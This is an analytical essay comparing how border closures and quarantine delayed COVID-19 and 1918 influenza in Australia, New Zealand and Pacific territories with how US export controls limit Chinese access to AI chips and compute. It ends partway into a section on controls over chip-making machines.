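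Quarantine can achieve much of what a ban achieves while letting people travel. Grépin, Aston and Burns report that in observational studies of national border programmes, quarantine with repeated tests detected about 80–95% of infected travellers, whether it lasted 14 days or only seven or eight. If the detected travellers isolate, finding 95% of infected travellers reduces introductions about as much as stopping 95% of trips. Compliance matters a great deal, and quarantine in a supervised facility worked better than quarantine at home. Strict measures can reduce introductions. For example, one genomic study from Switzerland found that the country's tightest border restrictions cut the number of viral lineages arriving from abroad by 86–98%.

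The benefit of a reduction of that size depends on local measures. Bou-Karroum and colleagues found that border closures were likely to work better when governments imposed them early and reduced transmission in the community. In one influenza model, extensive travel restrictions combined with preventive antiviral drugs and infant vaccination reduced infections by 77–87%, but travel restrictions alone had no effect on the number of infections at moderate or high transmissibility. In a few cases, border restrictions helped prevent spread outright. Some small island states kept out the 1918 influenza by closing their borders, and during COVID-19 several countries kept the virus from spreading at home for more than a year by combining strict borders and quarantine with strong domestic measures.

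## Closed borders in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand are the best-documented of the countries that held COVID-19 back for more than a year. In March 2020 both closed their borders to most foreigners, and they soon required nearly everyone they still admitted to spend 14 days in supervised quarantine. They suppressed the outbreaks that still occurred, vaccinated most adults during 2021, and then reopened. Most of their people therefore first caught the virus in 2022 or later, when vaccination had made it much less likely to kill them. Together these measures gained the two countries nearly two years, whereas a travel ban alone usually gains days or weeks.

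### A month from the first ban

From 1 February 2020, Australia refused entry to foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous 14 days. *Delaying the COVID-19 epidemic in Australia* (Adekunle, Meehan and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect with a model that linked epidemics in 200 countries through the number of airline passengers between them. In the model, Australia would have received more than 70 imported cases by 2 March without the ban, instead of the 15 it recorded. The ban thus cut imported cases by 79% and delayed widespread transmission by about four weeks. Later bans on travellers from Iran, South Korea and Italy made little further difference.

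At the epidemic's early growth rate, the logarithmic formula gives a delay of only nine or ten days for a 79% cut. The researchers' estimate is longer partly because they assumed slower spread in China from February, with each case infecting 1.73 other people instead of 2.63.

The model may have had the virus arriving too early. *A Review of COVID-19 Modelling Strategies in Three Countries* says the model implied that without travel bans the virus could have been spreading locally by 15 January, more than two weeks before the first ban began. Still, a four-week delay is close to the result in *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (Yang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), which used data from 165 countries and found that early travel controls delayed the first epidemic peak by an average of five weeks.

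The extra month did not keep the virus out. By 22 March Australia had confirmed 1,765 cases and seven deaths.

### From a month to two years

Both countries closed their borders to most non-residents around 20 March and went into national lockdown within days. Quarantine caught most infected arrivals, but it leaked repeatedly in both countries. The leaks were rare enough that contact tracers and lockdowns could end most chains of infection before they grew large. With open borders, new chains would have started faster than anyone could trace them.

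This also changed what a lockdown could achieve. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a lockdown under an elimination strategy as a circuit breaker. It lasts until local transmission stops, and people can then mix again without an immediate resurgence. A country that only tries to slow the virus has to keep restrictions of varying strength in place for much longer.

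The system did not always work. Australia had about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, mostly among older people in Victoria, the state with the most community spread. Outbreaks in a few care homes accounted for three quarters of the deaths.

When the borders closed, nobody knew whether a vaccine would work. Australian leaders wanted time to understand the virus and prepare hospitals, according to the official *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2024). The policy became one of waiting for a known remedy only in late 2020, when vaccine trials succeeded. Governments could then estimate how much longer they needed to keep the borders closed and what they would gain from it.

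Australia began vaccinating on 21 February 2021. In July its federal and state governments agreed to relax restrictions once 70% of adults had received two doses. They raised the target to 80% in August because the Delta variant spread more easily and caused more severe disease. The country reached 80% in November and more than 90% by the end of the year, according to the inquiry. By then New Zealand had given two doses to more than 90% of people aged 12 and over. It kept its strictest border restrictions for 709 days, until 26 February 2022.

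Omicron reached Australia as the country was reopening and caused what the inquiry calls its first true community-wide exposure, about 21 months after the first large waves in Europe and the United States. Nearly all of this lag was delay in the strict sense, because cases in Australia and New Zealand were growing quickly in March 2020 and only the controls prevented a similar wave.

### Deaths compared with other countries

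Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict. It is not affected by differences in how countries test for COVID-19 or record causes of death. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimated excess mortality for 34 countries by projecting each country's 2015–2019 trend forward. The table gives cumulative excess deaths per 100,000 people.

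| Country | 2020–2022 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 |
| Australia | 81 | 158 |
| Sweden | 131 | 169 |
| Canada | 142 | 172 |
| England and Wales | 268 | 366 |
| United States | 405 | 431 |

New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over the whole five years, even though COVID-19 caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths there by January 2024. This was partly because closed borders and distancing also kept out influenza and other infections. If New Zealand had matched the rate in England and Wales up to the end of 2022, about 15,000 more of its five million people would have died.

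Australia's result is less clear. By the end of 2022 it had done better than all four comparison countries outside the region, and at Canada's rate it would have had about 16,000 more deaths. But over five years, its figure is statistically indistinguishable from Canada's or from that of Sweden, which imposed unusually few restrictions in 2020.

Australia's excess deaths rose by 77 per 100,000 in 2023 and 2024, compared with 38 in Sweden and 30 in Canada, which could mean that Australia only postponed many of its deaths. But late deaths were not limited to countries that delayed the virus. Excess deaths rose by 98 per 100,000 in England and Wales, which had suffered a severe first wave.

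The estimate also depends on the projected trend. Australian death rates were falling by about 2% a year before the pandemic, and the estimate extends that decline to 2024. By a rough calculation, assuming a decline of only 1% a year would lower Australia's five-year excess from 158 to about 60. A similar correction would lower the figures for some other countries too, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures themselves. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed the order of countries for 2020–2022.

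The gap was widest before vaccines were common. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* compared deaths over a 52-week period before mass vaccination with the number expected without a pandemic. Deaths were 3–6% below the expected number in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, 15–20% above it in England and Wales, and at least 20% above it in the United States.

### What the closures cost

Governments had made no plans for closing the border. The Australian panel heard repeatedly that closing it was the most important decision of the pandemic, yet the inquiry's *Summary Report* notes that existing pandemic plans had ruled it out on the grounds that the public would not tolerate it. Officials therefore had to invent a system of exemptions as they went along. They answered requests slowly and granted few of them, and Australians abroad spent long periods apart from their children, partners and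 parents, sometimes in places where the risk of infection was much higher.

Citizens kept the right to return but could not always use it. Australia capped arrivals from July 2020. The Canberra news site Riotact reported that a parliamentary committee found a shortage of quarantine places was one of the main obstacles to bringing people home. More places would have let more people return without opening the border further, so part of this hardship came from poor preparation rather than from the delay itself.

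Foreign tourism almost disappeared. Before the pandemic, Australia received more than nine million visitors a year and New Zealand nearly four million. Migration fell as well, and in the year to June 2021 more people left Australia than arrived. The Australian government excluded temporary migrants from its wage subsidy, which in the inquiry's view worsened the later shortage of skilled workers.

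The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. Australian output fell by 6.9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but the country did better that year than every major advanced economy. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relation between border closures and economic growth in up to 182 countries. Among the richest third, though, growth was lower in countries with long closures than in those with short ones. National output also doesn't measure much of what people lost, such as time with dying relatives.

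Public spending limited the economic damage but caused problems of its own. Australia announced A$213.7 billion of support in March 2020 alone, and its inquiry judged that stimulus in 2021 and 2022 was excessive and added to inflation. In *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), the New Zealand government blames pandemic spending for higher house prices and says the debt has left less room to respond to future shocks. Some of this spending would have been necessary even with open borders, since countries that kept theirs open also had lockdowns and recessions.

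### A slow rollout and a late exit

Australia vaccinated slowly, which used up part of the time its closed borders had gained. It approved and secured vaccines later than some other countries and could make few of its own. Its low infection rate also weakened its claim on scarce doses, because other countries appeared to need them more. When Delta spread in mid-2021, too few people had been vaccinated, and several cities went back into long lockdowns, including Melbourne, whose sixth lockdown ended in October. The inquiry estimated that the lockdowns caused by the vaccine delays had a direct economic cost of A$31 billion.

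The panel judged that the original decision to buy time had saved lives and protected the health system and the economy. But it criticised officials for often continuing to act as if any increase in cases was unacceptable, instead of weighing the risks and costs of each measure once they understood the virus better. Health services also suffered, and one modelling study projects that disrupted screening will cause 1,186 additional deaths from bowel cancer by 2030. An earlier, privately funded review, described in The Conversation's *Australia's COVID response was overreach and worsened existing inequalities*, concluded that governments should have used lockdowns and border closures less.

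New Zealand held its inquiry in two phases. The first report, published in November 2024, found that lockdowns combined with tight borders were effective in 2020 and early 2021, but criticised a lack of long-term planning and delays in leaving the elimination strategy. The second phase covered February 2021 to October 2022. Its report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026), also found that elimination saved many lives, but said the government did not adapt early enough to later variants.

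The dispute over the exit centres on Auckland's last lockdown, which began in August 2021 and lasted more than three months. The Spinoff's *A Covid inquiry ends and another begins* reports that the inquiry's first phase judged this lockdown justified. 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026) reports that the second phase found it ran six days longer than the country's top health official had recommended. Six days is a small part of such a long lockdown. The more serious criticism is that the government had no regular process for reviewing whether elimination still made sense, so it was slow to consider an alternative once Delta had taken hold.

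The commissioners called elimination strategies "difficult to exit", as quoted in *Covid-19 Inquiry* (Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, 2026). They recommended that a government present elimination as temporary from the start and that a law or an independent board force it to review the strategy regularly. Australia's vaccination target served a similar purpose, because people then knew what would end the restrictions, but the country adopted it only 16 months after closing the border.

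### Where the same approach could work

Geography helped a great deal, because Australia and New Zealand have no land borders and few international airports, so officials could send nearly every arrival to quarantine. Boyd and colleagues found that among island countries that at some point banned all foreign arrivals, longer bans correlated strongly with lower excess mortality in 2020–2021 (−0.62). Elsewhere the correlation was weak (−0.13) and may have been due to chance.

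Even for islands, this doesn't prove that the bans saved lives. When the researchers adjusted for government corruption in the 19 islands with suitable data, the effect of the bans was no longer statistically significant. Well-run governments may have done many things better. Causation could also run the other way, since a country that has kept the virus out has a reason to stay closed, while one with a large epidemic gains little from doing so. Iceland and Japan had negative excess mortality in those two years without an elimination strategy.

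Acting early mattered because Australia and New Zealand closed while they still had few enough cases to eliminate. Boyd and colleagues found no relation between how soon a country closed and its mortality, but they counted days from 1 January 2020, which is a poor measure of earliness because the virus reached some countries weeks before others. Many Pacific islands had no infections when they closed in March, while a country with thousands of undetected infections early that month was already late.

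A remedy also has to reach the people who need it before the barrier fails. Hong Kong kept COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020 and 2021 but had a large Omicron epidemic in 2022. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) examines this epidemic, in which more than 9,000 people died within a few months. Hong Kong had gained about as much time as New Zealand, and vaccines had been available for about a year, but most residents over 80, who were among the most vulnerable, had not had two doses.

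### Quarantine without a vaccine, 1918–19

During the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, several Pacific territories delayed the disease, although no effective vaccine was coming. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) draws on records of border control in 11 Pacific territories. Four were protected by strict quarantine, which kept everyone under observation for five to seven days before they could land: American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms land at once, and the virus got in.

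| Territory | Strict quarantine | Arrival of the pandemic | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Yes | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Yes | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Yes | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Yes, on ships leaving Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No | About October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Western Samoa | No | Late 1918 | About 200 |

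Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population to influenza, while neighbouring American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths. Food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic in Western Samoa worse.

It is unclear why the disease killed fewer people where it arrived late. The virus may have become milder, and Tasmania's chief health officer described a milder infection than the mainland's. McLeod and colleagues also mention differences in existing immunity, poverty and crowding, but the surviving records are too sparse to test these explanations. Officials in 1918 could not have known that a later infection would be less deadly. If the virus had stayed as dangerous as it was in Western Samoa, a quarantine that eventually failed would mostly have delayed the deaths.

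## American controls on AI chips sold to China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Chips pass through many companies and countries before they reach a data centre, so they are much harder to control than arriving travellers were for Australia and New Zealand, which could send nearly all of them to quarantine. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies could still use about a seventh of the world's AI compute, because they had bought weaker chips legally, smuggled better ones, used Chinese-made chips and rented computers abroad. In an open market they would probably have had more, though less than twice as much. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals, which had probably become their largest source of compute.

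### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China must apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. For most of this period BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to advanced AI chips, so applicants could expect a refusal. The rules also cover chips that factories in Taiwan make for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology.

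BIS identifies controlled chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In October 2022 BIS set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training large models in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

Other controls depend on the buyer. Organisations on the Entity List need a licence even for many American goods that others in their country can buy freely. A listed company can try to avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to majority-owned subsidiaries, but in November it suspended that extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China (BIS, 2025).

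In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and similar technologies. In Toner's terms this is a frontier target, because the aim is to stay ahead of China rather than deny it any particular capability.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic performance but had slower data links. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended sales of both. It dropped the limit on data-link speed and added one on performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed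 the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200, its best chip at the time, but very fast memory.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, one aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Close allies would have kept easy access, while many other countries would have faced caps equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy*, 2025). The rule also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

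In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. The department allowed sales again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not recover.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's level. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume the seller ships to US customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think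 tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

Actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In November it stopped shipping again, although it had American approval. It had sold $2.4 billion of chips from that generation in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the rule could have permitted.

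### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its newest rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It therefore covers chips that Chinese companies use but don't own.

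The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule's main provision, which now requires a licence from any seller in the world that knows a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies if the compute is for companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, or for the foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips among them. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local companies and then rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for that too.

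Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily switch off chips that are already abroad, but most operators will want to buy the next generation.

The second main provision requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so they can keep equipping their data centres in those countries, while local competitors must apply for licences. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the department considers them less of a threat.

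The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Reuters notes that in the 18 months since the government promised a replacement, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

Some gaps remain. An operator could divide its Chinese business among small, unconnected sites, or a Chinese customer could hide behind a shell company. Chinese companies could also use data centres in the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that BIS has few tools to control this, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would give BIS authority over remote access by defining it as an export.

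### Chips redesigned for the rules, and stockpiles

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. The most complete count of Chinese purchases is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Much of its data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute.

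| Chip | Legal sales to China | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

These purchases, together with a small number of AMD chips, come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit the controls make up about 400,000 of the total. Because the threshold was badly chosen, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for a year, even though it performed almost as well as the best chip on the market.

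Each new rule stopped sales of a chip but let buyers keep using the ones they had, so every warning of a stricter rule was a reason to order early. The counts include these early orders without separating them from ordinary purchases, so adding a figure for stockpiles to the total would count the same chips twice. The stockpile that companies built up before October 2023 was worth at most about 217,000 H100-equivalents. Its importance fades quickly because the world's installed Nvidia compute doubles about every ten months. A stockpile that was 4% of the world total when the buying stopped would be about 1% twenty months later.

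### Smuggling

Smugglers usually order chips through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer, and brokers then send the servers containing them to China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through one such company. Investigators have also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company whose Malaysian data centres appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than the company had imported. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules.

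Dealers inside China can sell the chips fairly openly, since Chinese law does not forbid it. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. Universities also buy on this market. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026.

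Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, most likely about 25%. The result is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000.

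The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI chose it partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and small changes in it have a large effect on the result. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but its range of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps almost entirely with Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to single cases. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

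Trade statistics provide a partial check on Epoch AI's range. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of smuggled servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have been smuggled through Malaysia alone. The low end of the range therefore looks easy to reach, but the trade data provide little evidence about the high end.

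### Renting computers abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips in data centres outside China even if it was barred from buying them. It signed a contract with a data centre, sent its data and programs over the internet, and received a trained model back. American travel restrictions in early 2020 had a similar weakness, because they covered arrivals from China while the virus came in from Italy.

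Tan describes several such deals. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Blackwells through a Japanese company for $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many customers reserved capacity for five to seven years.

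The total computing power that Chinese customers rent from cloud companies is very uncertain because the companies do not publish it. ChinaTalk added up known and suspected projects, allowed for undiscovered ones, and estimated about one million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower bound of 670,000, based on reported deals, and an upper bound of nine million, which is all the computing power available for commercial rent worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

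If companies and governments fully enforced the new rule, Chinese developers could lose most of this compute, which is more than a third of the total ChinaTalk estimates they can use. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences, the exemptions cover some of the use, and part of the demand will shift to chips below the threshold or to smuggling.

### How much less compute Chinese developers have

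ChinaTalk's estimate for all sources together is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |

A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs for training and for its users, and also came to 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the second writer admits that the agreement could be luck.

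About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by then, so Chinese companies could use about 14% of the total, or 9% excluding rented computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at around five million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI could use 1.7 million, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts in all of China.

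Estimating how much of that gap the controls caused requires a guess at what Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. Nvidia reported in late 2023 that China and a few smaller markets under the same restrictions had recently brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had acquired that share of the world's AI compute, they would have had four to five million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their actual 2.8 million is 30–44% less, and the 1.8 million of those in China itself is 55–64% less.

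These percentages are probably too high, because American companies have increased their spending enormously since 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept up even with free access to chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With 15% of the world's compute, Chinese companies would have had three million H100-equivalents, hardly more than they actually have. But the chip shortage may explain some of their lack of revenue, since it limits how many paying users they can serve. A 10% to 40% reduction in usable compute seems plausible, but ChinaTalk's range for the total is wide enough to allow anything from no reduction to a much larger one.

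New supply in 2026 suggests that the shortfall is growing. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China made up about 2% of its reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Together these two sources come to about 6% of Nvidia's output, compared with the 20–25% that China used to buy. That is a drop of roughly 70% or more, which smuggling and renting have to make up. King projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute in 2026 as American ones.

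### Training models and running them

A shortage of compute affects training a model differently from running it. A developer trains a model once, on one large group of connected chips, and can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer or putting off other work. Running the model for users, known as inference, takes compute for every answer. With half as many chips, a developer can run only about half as many copies at once.

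A developer can therefore protect its training by cutting the compute that serves its users. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and splits them evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. If controls take away 40 units and it keeps all 50 for research, it has only 10 left for inference, so a 40% cut in compute becomes an 80% cut in the number of copies it can run. Developers probably spread the cut more evenly than this, but a company trying to catch up has a strong incentive to protect research.

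The H20 trains models slowly because it does arithmetic slowly, but inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may even serve users better than an H100, although it counts as only 15% of an H100-equivalent. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable measure of training capacity but understate how many copies of a model China can run. The loss of the H20 in 2025 mainly hurt inference, whereas access to the H200 would have helped both training and inference.

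Rented computers have been especially useful for training. ChinaTalk doubts this, because data takes time to travel between China and a distant data centre. The objection seems weak, since the chips used for a training run sit together and need little contact with China. A reader's comment on the article makes the same point and suggests that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the larger obstacle. Those restrictions also make it awkward to serve Chinese users from abroad, so the November 2026 rule is likely to hinder training more than inference.

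China's chips are also widely scattered, which a national total doesn't show. Tan notes that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to refine an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. One of Huawei's large data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In theory, 2.8 million H100-equivalents are enough for many large training runs at once, but no single Chinese company can use more than part of them.

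### What the controls cost

The most direct cost is lost sales. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025. Nvidia's overall loss is harder to estimate because customers elsewhere have been competing for a limited supply of its chips. Its revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that included the $2.4 billion of sales to China. As long as other buyers take every chip Nvidia can make, blocking a sale to China mostly changes who gets the chip. Nvidia would lose more if demand elsewhere weakened.

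Enforcement has been slow as well as expensive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the investigation of Megaspeed that the Commerce Department opened in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to add it but the Commerce Department had not. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, which weakened Nvidia's influence on export policy just as the new rule appeared.

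Government auditors have found that BIS is already stretched checking hardware shipments. The new rule leaves much of the work to data centres, which must identify their customers and those customers' owners. Tan expects this to raise their costs, and some may switch to Chinese chips to avoid it, although China currently has few to export. The rule also means that countries such as Malaysia and Thailand give up Chinese business for the sake of an American policy. The same kind of friction helped to end the January 2025 rule.

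The United States may lose some information and bargaining power too. While Chinese developers rented American chips, intelligence agencies may have been able to see what they were working on. The government could also threaten to cut off access in a crisis, though Tan points out that it can use that threat only once.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electronics and powerful magnets. China makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons makers depend on. In 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs by announcing sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. So the chip controls hurt the United States in a different industry, and it had to suspend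 part of them to get the minerals back.

That truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The two governments extended it by just two months in September 2026, while American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit on 19 November was friendly, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The deadline for overseas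 data centres comes more than five weeks after the truce expires, so China can wait to see whether the United States enforces the rule before deciding how to respond.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia argues that broad access to its chips ties foreign developers to American technology. Engineers who build their systems around Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, and each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei. On this view, the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the money to improve, and the United States eventually loses both sales and leverage.

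Supporters of the controls reply that the chips help Chinese developers catch up now, while any loyalty they create is uncertain. They also doubt that China would accept the dependence. The Chinese government has pressed companies to use domestic chips, restricted the H20 after the United States allowed it, and shown little enthusiasm for the offer of the H200. The controls may be part of the reason. A cautious government that had seen the United States allow, ban and again allow the same chip within two years would want its own supply, whatever the current rule.

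Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government does, since they have paid smugglers up to twice the normal price for them. They also have few alternatives. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia this decade, even if it meets its own targets. The controls have given China a stronger reason to end its dependence on American chips, but it has not yet done so.

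The argument from dependence is most persuasive for chips only slightly better than what China can make. Selling such a chip takes business from Huawei while adding little to what Chinese developers could do anyway. The H20 was close to being such a chip, at least for training. The argument is much weaker for Blackwells, which would quickly add a lot of training capacity and which Chinese developers have been eager to use even without owning them.

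## Controls on the machines that make chips

China would need fewer American chips if it could make enough good ones itself, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory that Chinese companies need to make them. These controls take years to affect AI models, because a factory can keep producing chips with the machines it already has. Their effects may also last longer than those of controls on finished chips, because the most important machine took its only manufacturer nearly two decades to develop. The controls have kept Chinese factories at least a generation behind, and a shortage of memory now limits how many good AI chips China can finish.

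### Lithography and memory

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern or add material, and the factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 7 nanometres (nm). The names no longer match the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number means more densely packed transistors.

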